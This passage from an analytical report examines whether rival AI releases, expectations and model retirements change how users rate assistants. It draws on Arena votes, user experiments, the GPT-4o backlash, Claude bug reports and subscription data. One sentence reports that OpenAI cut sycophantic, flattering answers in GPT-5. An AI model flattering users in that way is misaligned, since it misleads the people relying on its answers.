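Arena votes can be used to test a small version of what the analyst experienced on returning from a week with a better rival, because the site, not the voter, chose which models appeared in each battle. Chen and colleagues examined 916,214 votes to see whether people judged a pair of models more harshly when their previous battle had included a stronger model.

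Arena voters did not become harsher after seeing a strong model. For every 100 points higher the better of the two previous models was rated, the chance of a "both are bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. A 100-point lead on Arena's scale means that the stronger model scores about 64% against the weaker one. When each voter was compared only with themselves, the drop was 0.25 percentage points. Both estimates suggest that voters became milder, which fits assimilation better than contrast, but the effect is tiny.

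If standards follow a running average at all, each new answer must have very little weight to fit these votes. A lead of 100 rating points is about 0.58 units on the scale of q and s, assuming people compare answers on the same scale they use to accept or reject them. If the weight a of the latest experience were 0.5, one battle with a model 100 points stronger would raise the voter's standard by 0.29 units and the share of "both are bad" votes by more than four percentage points. If a were 0.01, the share would rise by about 0.08 percentage points, still slightly above the top of the study's 95% interval, 0.07.

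That favours slow drift, which also fits the large rise over many months. It is evidence against the kind of contrast effect that Radbruch and Schiprowski found among interviewers.

The analyst's case is still open, because one blind battle gives a user far less exposure to a rival than a week of use. A hundred answers from a rival can shift a user's standard a lot even if each one shifts it only slightly. The analyst also knew which product she was using and saw its answers about her own contracts, so she could connect the better work with a product she might switch to. An Arena voter learned the models' names only after voting, and then compared two other models, perhaps days later or on an unrelated question.

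The test may also understate short-term contrast on Arena. A model's rating reflects its average strength, but a strong model can give a poor answer in a particular battle, and a weak one can do well on an easy prompt. Such cases would weaken the measured link between the previous battle and the next vote. The test also excludes people who left after one battle, who may include some of the most disappointed.

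### Releases, and what the log leaves out

If rivals' releases raise users' standards, votes might get harsher soon after each launch. Chen and colleagues examined the five times a model stronger than all its predecessors first appeared on Arena. "Both are bad" votes on pairs of unchanged models fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April 2024, but rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May. Two other arrivals had no clear effect. The largest rise, 8.7 points, came in August 2024 in the same week as a surge in traffic, so a change in who was voting may explain it. The date a model first appeared on Arena also doesn't show when voters began using it, and if standards rise slowly, there might be no jump at all.

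The votes establish that judgments of unchanged models became harsher, but not that rivals were the reason. The log doesn't record which other AI products voters used. Over the whole period, "both are bad" votes became more common almost exactly in step with the average quality of the models on the site. But that average climbed in nearly a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily, such as public familiarity with AI's mistakes, would fit just as well. Arena voters had also chosen to spend time comparing AI models, and they may notice progress sooner than people who open an assistant to get something done.

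The data end in August 2024, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Peter Gostev of Arena covered later votes in a conference talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026). In battles between the top 25 models, he puts the share of "both are bad" votes at 17% to 20% before reasoning models, about 12% after OpenAI released o1, and about 9% by early 2026. Because the models in these battles kept changing, the share could fall without people becoming more lenient. The fall means that q rose relative to s, which could have happened with a fixed standard or with one that rose more slowly than the models improved. Gostev attributes temporary increases in some categories to changing expectations and harder questions.

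The voting procedure also changed. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an interface launched in May 2025 lets people continue a conversation after they have voted and seen the models' names. The site then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. This is closer to the analyst's experience, because voters know which model has just impressed them. But the winning answer can change the quality of the new models' answers as well as the voter's standard.

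### What people read about a model

Blind votes remove the expectations that every user of a commercial product has about how good the model is. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, varied those expectations while controlling the model itself. They recruited 162 people in the United States and gave each of them one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first saw a page that introduced their model with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw an accurate description, a third saw a description of a stronger model than the one they had, and the rest saw a description of a weaker one. For instance, someone using GPT-3.5 might see a page about GPT-5.

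Each person then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. They rated the model's usefulness and intelligence before and after the session.

| Average rating before use | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

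The gap between the oversold and undersold groups' ratings was statistically significant on both scales. Most of the gap in intelligence ratings came from underselling, since the inflated description raised ratings barely above those for the accurate description. The page also compared the model with others in its family, so the undersold group believed that better versions existed. The experiment can't separate the effect of that belief from the effect of the low scores.

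After the three tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, with larger changes when the description was further from the truth. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. They test the gap before use and the later changes, but not the remaining gap, so it is less certain that the gap persisted than the paper's title suggests.

A GPT-5 judge scored the finished work. Quality rose with the model's real strength (a standardised effect of 0.44), while the description had no significant effect. The change in people's impressions had almost no relation to the quality of their work, with coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, neither significant. It was closely related to whether people felt the model had met their expectations, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50, and to whether they had gained confidence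 in working with it.

These correlations need some caution because the two answers partly measure the same thing. People who say a model exceeded their expectations will naturally also say their opinion of it has improved. The quality scores were also noisy, which makes a link between quality and impressions harder to detect. The judge's correlation with human raters was only about 0.30, which was as good as the raters' agreement with one another.

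For thumbs data, the most useful result may be that expectations pushed different ratings in opposite directions. On the last task, oversold users were less satisfied relative to their expectations than undersold users, averaging 2.06 against 2.37 on a three-point scale. Yet their overall opinion of the model remained higher, according to Morabito and colleagues, so the flattering description did more than raise their standard. Oliver's model allows for both effects of a high expectation. A thumbs-up rates one answer, much as the task question rated one task, but users giving it aren't asked about their expectations, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

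Morabito and colleagues apply their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. That seems too broad, because Arena hides the models' names, as they recommend. Their experiment is more relevant to ratings inside a product, where the model's name is at the top of the screen.

### Using a stronger AI first

The participants in that experiment read about other models but used only one. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of actual exposure. Its 354 participants checked a simulated program that drew a box around the face in each of a series of blurred photographs. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In a first session of 40 photographs, the program was right 80%, 60% or 40% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then read that the program was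 being updated, and all groups went through the same second session, in which it was right 60% of the time.

Participants who began with the 80% version did not seem disappointed by the second version, as they should have been if the first session had set a standard. On a seven-point scale of accuracy and trustworthiness, they gave the second version 3.34, compared with 3.43 from the group that started at 60% and 3.38 from the group that started at 40%. These differences are well within chance. Participants accepted more of the first version's boxes when it was more accurate, so they had noticed how good it was. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated.

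This is evidence against a strong contrast effect, but the experiment differs from the analyst's case. The first session lasted only about four minutes. The program was an updated version of the same product, so nobody had a rival in mind. The questions were about accuracy and trust, which people can estimate without saying whether they are satisfied. The published averages and spreads also give a 95% interval of about −0.35 to +0.27 points for the difference between the 80% and 40% groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest contrast effect.

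Experience with AI can also carry over in the other direction. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For every ten points higher that people estimated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher, although its real accuracy differed between tasks. The paper also cites work by Richardson and others in which one poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. If good experiences spread in the same way, a week with an excellent rival might make the analyst think better of AI in general, including her usual assistant. She might then forgive its omissions, or she might expect it to find the conflicting clauses too and be more annoyed when it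 didn't.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people use a stronger chatbot and then rate answers from a weaker one. Chen and colleagues call this the most direct next test. They propose giving people stronger or weaker AI for similar tasks, then showing everyone the same saved pairs of answers. Participants would choose the better answer in each pair and say whether each answer was acceptable, which would separate a change in their standards from a change in which answer they prefer. Repeating the ratings later would show how long any effect lasts.

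## When users compare a model with the version it replaced

Companies run a rough version of this experiment on their own users whenever they replace a model. People who used the old version last week rate the new one's answers this week. The old version is an outside option that users know well, even if they can no longer choose it.

The old version's effect on ratings should be easier to study than a competitor's. Nearly every established user has used the old version, and the company's log shows how often and for what, whereas only some users try a rival and the company can't see which. The company also knows the exact date of the change. If users judge each answer against a running average of the answers they have seen, the old version's influence should fade with each new answer once the company withdraws it.

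The old version may also be better in some ways and worse in others. Suppose a new version's answers are one unit more accurate than the old version's but one unit less warm, and each user's perceived quality is a weighted average of the two traits, with weight w on accuracy. The change in perceived quality is

w·(+1) + (1 − w)·(−1) = 2w − 1.

If every user's standard has settled at the old version's quality, both groups give the old version a thumbs-up 50% of the time. Users with w = 0.8 give the new version a thumbs-up 65% of the time, and users with w = 0.2 do so 35% of the time. If the first group makes up 60% of raters, the overall share rises from 50% to 53%. The company sees a slight improvement, although the other 40% of raters are much less satisfied than before.

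### The replacement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a single auto-switching system", meaning that software called a router chose which model answered each question. Users protested, and the headline of Goldman (2025), *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, attributes the protest to the router.

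GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on most tests. VentureBeat reported that it scored 94.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with GPT-4o's 71%, and 74.9% on practical coding tasks, compared with 30.8%. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering, cutting sycophantic answers from 14.5% to under 6%. Within hours of the release, users complained that it was cold, robotic and less creative.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

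*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most detailed study of the first protest. It covers 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to demand rights or a say in the decision (28% against 15%). Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 52% made such demands. The posts came from only 381 accounts that used the hashtag, so they can't show how many ChatGPT users were unhappy.

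Lai's result on choice matters for thumbs data because some users may press thumbs-down to protest against a model's removal, whatever they think of the answer. The rating formula has no term for protest, so these clicks would look as if users were holding the answers to a higher standard. Bringing the old model back could then raise the new model's ratings, because some protesters would calm down and the people who liked the new model least would switch back and stop rating it. In the example above, if everyone with w = 0.2 went back to the old version, the new version's share would rise from 53% to 65% with no change in its answers.

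*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and its successors really were colder, which no published study known to its authors had measured, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. Users also had other complaints. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one comment about weak reasoning and contradictions, and another about uneven performance across tasks.

### What the blind test could show

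Soon after the launch, an anonymous developer built a website where people could compare the two models without knowing which was which. Visitors chose between two answers to the same prompt, for 5, 10 or 20 rounds. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5, while a substantial share preferred GPT-4o.

This result could mean that users were split, or that nobody could tell the models apart. About a third of people who pick at random for ten rounds will choose one model at least seven times, and they will probably report a preference for it. The spread of individual scores would be more informative. Random picking produces a score of 9–1 or 10–0 only about 2% of the time, so many such scores in both directions would show that users really were divided. VentureBeat didn't report individual scores, and people chose whether to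 take the test and whether to post their results.

The design also removed much of what users had complained about. The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, because visitors could otherwise have recognised them too easily. GPT-5 answered without its reasoning mode, and visitors judged single answers to the site's prompts rather than long conversations of their own. A fairer test of the complaints would give people who say they miss GPT-4o unlabelled, full-length answers from both models to questions from their own chat histories. Even that test would show only which model they preferred, not whether either met their standard.

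### Later retirements

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that newer models now had the improvements users had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The number of users who chose the old model may be smaller than the number who preferred it. OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of them could not choose it.

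Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters were still active in October 2026, with one asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights. Others complained in a question-and-answer session with Altman on Reddit that newer models had become stupider.

A running average does not easily explain a preference that lasts eight months, because a few hundred answers from newer models should have replaced GPT-4o as the reference. Some supporters still had access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets developers use its models in their own software, so they could have kept comparing it with newer models. Others may remember GPT-4o at its best, or care more about warmth than accuracy.

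By November 2026, users were making the same complaint about a much newer model. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that when OpenAI set the date, fans called the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. OpenAI's models became far more capable between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2, so complaints at both ends of that period are poor evidence of a general decline. They are more consistent with users being attached to a familiar version or to particular traits. News reports and hashtags also over-represent unhappy users, since people content with a replacement have little reason to post about it.

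### Moving to a smaller model within one session

Sometimes the model changes in the middle of a conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on newer models, so users could scroll up and compare the new answers with the old ones.

Usage limits usually move people to a weaker model. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* says that at launch, free users got 10 GPT-5 messages every five hours and Plus subscribers got 80 every three hours, after which a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, took over. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI raised the Plus limit to 160 messages. By GPT-6, free users had unlimited everyday text chats with one model, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance move automatically to GPT-5.6.

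These users have just seen better answers, often on the same subject, so any contrast effect should be strong here. Suppose the full model's answers have quality 1.5 and the mini model's have quality 0.5. A user who has used only the mini model has a standard of 0.5 and gives it a thumbs-up half the time. The table shows the running average's prediction for the mini model's next answer after that user has tried the full model.

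| Answers just seen from the full model | a = 0.5 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 27% | 48% |
| 80 | 27% | 37% |

A company could use this difference to estimate a from its own log. If ratings of the mini model are equally low after 10 and 80 answers from the full model, standards adjust quickly. If they are lower after 80, standards adjust slowly. The comparison is imperfect because people who send 80 messages differ from people who send 10, and reaching a limit is annoying in itself. But OpenAI said that GPT-5.5's limits for free users could vary with system conditions. Similar users would then reach the limit after different numbers of messages, for reasons unrelated to them, and the company could compare their ratings.

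Any such analysis needs a log of which model wrote each answer, not just which one the user selected. Wu recounts that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of the user's choice. Without a record of the switch, a company could count a thumbs-down for the substitute against GPT-4o, the model the user had selected.

### When the product did get worse

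Users may complain because the product has become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was an early attempt to check this. It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around it. Those marks would break a program that ran the code directly but would hardly bother a person reading it. The tests showed that the answers had changed, but not that GPT-4 had become worse for the typical user.

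In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported poor answers, and the company found three faults in the systems that run its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

- a routing error tied to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour;
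- a wrong setting on some servers, which corrupted the output of several models;
- a compiler bug, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

An average rating would have hidden most of this. Suppose a fault lowers quality from 1.0 to −1.0 for users with a standard of 0, so the affected answers get 27% thumbs-up rather than 73%. The overall thumbs-up share falls by about seven points if the fault affects 16% of answers, but by only half a point if it affects 1%, a drop that is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. The drop would be larger if people who get broken answers are more likely to rate them.

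Similar complaints returned in spring 2026, this time about Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and related products. Fortune had reported on the backlash by 14 April (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made the model forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which lowered code quality.

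Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. The writing instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them. The instruction took effect on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, so anyone comparing the new model with Opus 4.6 from the week before was also comparing two sets of instructions. The fault lay in the product around the model and never affected the API, so test questions sent through the API would have shown no problem.

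OpenAI made a smaller mistake of this kind. Its release notes say that it unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned in the Extended setting in January 2026 and restored the earlier level on 4 February.

### Telling a changed product from a changed standard

The possible causes of a fall in ratings leave different patterns.

| What to check | The product got worse | Users' standard rose after a rival's release | Users prefer the old version's traits |
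|---|---|---|---|
| Saved test questions, rerun in the live product | Worse answers | Same quality as before | Better on some traits, worse on others |
| Ratings of an older version still in service | Steady, unless it has the same fault | Fall too | Steady |
| New users | As dissatisfied as established users | Harsher only if they know better AI | Mostly unaffected |
| Who is unhappy | Users of the affected model, setting or hardware | Users of the rival, whichever version they rate | Users who relied on the lost traits |
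| Timing | Starts with a fault and ends with its repair | Follows use of the rival, perhaps slowly | Starts at the switch and may fade as users adjust |

None of these checks is reliable alone. An older version's ratings can fall because it shares a fault with the new one. One of the 2025 bugs, for example, also affected the older Claude Opus 3, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). New users may have raised their standards elsewhere, as newcomers to Chatbot Arena apparently had.

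Rerunning saved questions is the most direct check, but the grading has to stay constant too. That is easy for code or arithmetic, but when people grade open-ended writing, their standards can rise along with users'. The same graders should therefore see the saved old answers and the new ones together, unlabelled and in random order. The questions should run through the live product with the same settings and hidden instructions that users get. They should also include long conversations, since the forgetfulness bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

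The timing of a fall in ratings can be a misleading guide to its cause. According to Anthropic's log, the first of the Claude bugs began on 5 August 2025, two days before OpenAI released GPT-5. A fall in Claude's ratings that month could have come from the bug, from users who had tried GPT-5, or from both. The bug affected only some of Claude's answers, so comparing ratings of affected and unaffected answers over the same days would have helped to separate the two causes.

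## Who is still there to rate after a rival's release

The checks above rely on people who still use and rate the product. After a rival's release, some users leave, and others keep both products but take certain questions to the rival. These changes can move a product's average rating even when nobody's opinion has changed, or hide a real change of opinion. If the analyst cancels her subscription, for example, the company stops receiving her thumbs-down ratings.

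### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described her choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy customers can stop buying, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, the firm loses revenue but doesn't learn what went wrong, as it could from a complaint. Loyal customers wait longer before leaving and complain more in the meantime.

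A thumbs-down is a form of voice that takes little effort. Users who exit give no ratings, so their dissatisfaction is missing from thumbs data. Hirschman also argued that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave for a better alternative, although their complaints would have been the most useful. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly because their most demanding customers could send goods by truck instead of pressing for better service. A strong rival could similarly raise an assistant's ratings by drawing away its most demanding users.

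People complain more when they can't easily leave. The Decoder reports that a few of the users who protested against GPT-4o's removal considered moving to Google's Gemini, but for many, the AI companion they had lost could not exist outside OpenAI's products, so they could only protest. Someone who just wants contracts summarised can switch to a rival without complaining. Some of these users may also give a few thumbs-downs before they leave. The average rating would then dip after the rival's release and recover once they had gone, with no change to the product.

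### Subscribers who switch

In *Competition in Generative AI*, the largest study of users leaving AI providers, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) searched 114 billion card transactions by 174 million US consumers, from January 2021 to April 2026, for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The main analysis covers 82 million of these consumers because it keeps only months with at least 20 transactions, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026). In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four providers; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic.

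Only 20% to 45% of subscribers were still paying the same provider after a year, with OpenAI keeping the most. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, reports that 77% of OpenAI's first-time subscribers were still paying after one month, 55% after six months and about 45% after twelve, compared with about 70% after a year for Netflix and Spotify. Most of OpenAI's losses came in the first six months. Of the subscribers who lasted that long, about 82% (45 out of 55) lasted another six months. A company's long-standing subscribers have therefore passed up many chances to leave, and they probably like the product more than the average person who tried it.

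Egan and colleagues also found that switching rises around major model releases. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to that company or renewed with it rose by about 25% that month and by 23% the next. If these increases are relative, they may involve few people. For example, if 2% of a rival's subscribers switched in an ordinary month, a 25% increase would raise that share to 2.5%. For ratings, the duration of the effect matters more than its size, because excluding the first week after a launch doesn't remove an effect that lasts at least two months.

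Users also switch for reasons unrelated to the new model's answers, so a product can lose users who were happy with its answers. Faisal reports that Anthropic's share of buyers tripled between January and April 2026, and links the growth to the launch of Claude 4.6. But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) places the steepest rise in new subscribers between late January and the end of February, when Anthropic was in a public dispute with the US Department of Defense and had run Super Bowl advertisements mocking ChatGPT's plans for advertising. Price also matters. According to Faisal, Egan and colleagues estimate that a 10% price increase would cut demand by 46%.

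Egan and colleagues found that many subscribers paid for more than one service (multi-homing), but that this became less common as the models grew more capable. A second assistant adds little when the first can already do most of the same work. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, quotes an attorney who compares experienced users' several subscriptions to a mechanic's set of screwdrivers, but notes that multi-homing has become less common. If the decline continues, more of the people who prefer a rival will leave instead of staying and giving lower ratings.

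YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used email receipts to follow 43,296 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025, including 2,439 who were also paying for Claude. Six months later, 72.5% of those with both subscriptions still had ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of the others. Among the people who had started with both, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT, so most of those who dropped ChatGPT kept paying for Claude. People with both subscriptions had chosen to pay for a second assistant, so they may have been less satisfied with ChatGPT from the start.

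People who cancel a subscription can keep using the free version and rating its answers. The card data exclude people who never paid and those whose employer pays. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* that more than 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures on how many free users stop using an assistant after a rival's release.

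App data suggest that a release also brings new users to AI assistants, including rival ones. Cohen and colleagues tracked the mobile apps of seven assistants worldwide from May 2023 to December 2025. The total number of daily users grew in the 30 days after each of the 15 major launches, by an average of 13.7%. ChatGPT's user base grew when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude's grew when OpenAI released o3. Press coverage or a general upward trend could explain some of this growth, and the 30-day periods sometimes overlapped.

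This doesn't contradict the card data, since a product can lose some users to a rival while gaining more from elsewhere. But the newcomers also change the average rating. If 100 existing raters give a product 78% thumbs-up and 14 newcomers give it 90%, the overall share rises to 79.5%. Newcomers who have used better AI could lower the share instead, and first-time voters on Chatbot Arena did become harsher over time.

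### Users who keep both

Far more people use several assistants than pay for them. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. In the previous month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. But only about 43% named different main assistants for different kinds of task. Many people have therefore used a rival without relying on it.

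Users who divide their work among assistants do so fairly consistently. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Gemini had 25% of users overall but 15% for coding. An average rating for ChatGPT therefore leaves out many coding questions that its own users take to Claude. Zou surveyed users only once, so the results can't show how much of this division began with a particular release.

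People who use several assistants may also be harder to please. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people in late 2025, mostly through online technology communities. Of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two assistants in the past six months. Among 45 Claude users, those who used more assistants were less satisfied with Claude (a rank correlation of −0.39). The correlation was weaker for ChatGPT (−0.15) and close to zero for Gemini (−0.07), and neither was statistically significant. Even the Claude result could arise because dissatisfied users look for alternatives.

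The same survey found a much larger gap among ChatGPT users. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.16 out of 5, while those who had tried another assistant first gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that the second group judged ChatGPT by expectations formed elsewhere, which would fit the idea that a rival can raise users' standards. The gap could also arise because many people who began with ChatGPT have had years to leave if they disliked it, so those who remain are mostly satisfied. Awan and colleagues use this explanation, known as survivorship bias, for their finding that people who had used ChatGPT longer were more satisfied with it.

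An outage is useful for studying these questions because it sends people to rivals for a reason unrelated to how satisfied they are. There seems to be no careful study of where users went during ChatGPT outages. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports that during one outage, searches for Claude nearly doubled and traffic to DeepSeek rose by 109%. Neither figure shows how many of these people were regular ChatGPT users or whether they went back.

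Better evidence comes from outside AI. In October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, analysed minute-by-minute tracking data from panels in the United States and Spain. People who already used alternatives moved to them at roughly ten times the rate of people who didn't. The share of time that the heaviest users of Meta's services spent on them fell further over the next four weeks. If AI users behave similarly, those who already use several models will be the first to take their questions elsewhere, and they will keep asking some of them there.

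In a field experiment reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to use Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for two weeks. Those who accepted came to think better of Bing, and about a third of them chose to keep using it. Simply making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Trying the rival mattered much more than knowing it existed, as it does in most of the theories of satisfaction.

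The experiment measured which search engine people chose, not how they rated the results, but it illustrates a difficulty with the analyst's case. The people who liked a rival most have stayed with it, so those who return are not a random sample of everyone who tried it. Their ratings will therefore tend to understate how much trying the rival lowered opinions of the original product.

### Splitting the change in the average

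A company can separate these effects if it can sort its users into groups, such as those who use only its product and those who also use a rival. For group g, let n be the number of answers the group receives, r the fraction of those answers it rates, and p its thumbs-up share. The product's average is

P = Σ n_g·r_g·p_g / Σ n_g·r_g.

The average can therefore change because p changes within a group, because n changes as people or questions move elsewhere, or because r changes as people become more or less inclined to rate. If m is a group's share of all ratings, the total change is

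ΔP = Σ m̄_g·Δp_g + Σ p̄_g·Δm_g,

where Δ means the value after the release minus the value before, and a bar means the average of the two. The first sum is the change within groups. The second is the composition effect, which the company can divide further by changing n first, with r at its old value, and then changing r.

Suppose 100 users each rate this product once a month. Eighty use only it, and 80% of them give it a thumbs-up. The other 20 also use a rival, and 70% of them give this product a thumbs-up, so the overall share is 78%. The rival then releases a better model, and the thumbs-up share among those 20 users falls to 55%.

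| | Ratings from single-product users | Ratings from multi-homing users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 80, with 80% thumbs-up | 20, with 70% thumbs-up | 78.0% |
| After it, if nobody leaves | 80, with 80% thumbs-up | 20, with 55% thumbs-up | 75.0% |
| If half the multi-homing users leave | 80, with 80% thumbs-up | 10, with 55% thumbs-up | 77.2% |
| If all of them leave | 80, with 80% thumbs-up | None | 80.0% |

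The more multi-homing users the company loses, the higher its average rating. When half of them leave, harsher ratings from those who stay lower the average by 2.3 points, but the group's smaller share of ratings offsets two-thirds of that drop. When all of them leave, the average is two points higher than before the release, although the company has lost a fifth of its raters.

How often users rate can matter just as much. If the ten remaining multi-homing users lose interest and rate half as often, the average becomes 78.5%, slightly above its level before the release. If they are annoyed and rate twice as often, it becomes 75.0%, although the users and their opinions are the same in both cases.

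The example assumes that the multi-homing users who leave are no unhappier than those who stay, but Hirschman's argument gives reason to doubt this. At 55% thumbs-up, 11 of the 20 are satisfied and nine are not. If three satisfied and seven dissatisfied users leave, eight of the remaining ten give a thumbs-up, and the group's recorded share rises from 70% to 80%. The split then shows an improvement within the group even though its members became less satisfied. To avoid this mistake, the company has to compare the remaining users with their own earlier ratings, as the study of prize-winning books used each reader's earlier ratings.

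Actual departures may be too slow to move the average this much. If the two groups leave at the six-month rates that YipitData found for ChatGPT subscribers, about 64 single-product users and 14.5 multi-homing users remain. With thumbs-up shares of 80% and 55% respectively, the average is 75.4%, compared with 75.0% if nobody leaves. At those rates, harsher ratings from people who stay affect the average far more than departures do, unless those who leave are much unhappier than the rest of their group.

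A company can't make this split from its own log, because the log doesn't record who uses a rival. It can group users by subscription plan, length of membership or what they ask, but each group will contain both kinds of user.

### Questions that go elsewhere

Even if every user stays, a rival's release can change which questions they bring to an assistant. Suppose the assistant gets 90% thumbs-up on emails and 60% on contracts, and each accounts for half its ratings, so its average is 75%. Even if the assistant and its users' standards stay the same, the average rises to 85% if users take four-fifths of their contract questions to the rival, and falls to 65% if they take four-fifths of their email questions instead.

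The effect on ratings depends on what the rival does well. A specialist tool will probably take the difficult work that general assistants handle badly, which will raise the general assistants' ratings. A free assistant built into a phone or email program is more likely to take the easy requests. The specialist tool's own ratings may even fall as it gains users, because the new users bring harder problems.

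Sorting ratings by task accounts for only part of this. The analyst might take her longest contracts to the rival and keep the simple ones with her usual assistant, which would raise the usual assistant's ratings for "contracts". Chen and colleagues had the same problem with Arena prompts, whose recorded labels explained little of the variation in votes.

Direct measurements exist for some of these effects, but none of them links a rival's release to thumbs data.

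| Effect | Measured for AI products | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Users become harsher | Arena voters judged unchanged models more harshly over time | A rival's release has the same effect on thumbs ratings |
| Users leave | Paying users switch more often around major releases | The people who leave would have given lower ratings |
| Questions move | Users take different tasks to different assistants | A release moves enough questions to change the average |
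| Users rate more or less often | No measurement around a rival's release | Using a rival changes how often people rate the original product |

### Lessons from product reviews

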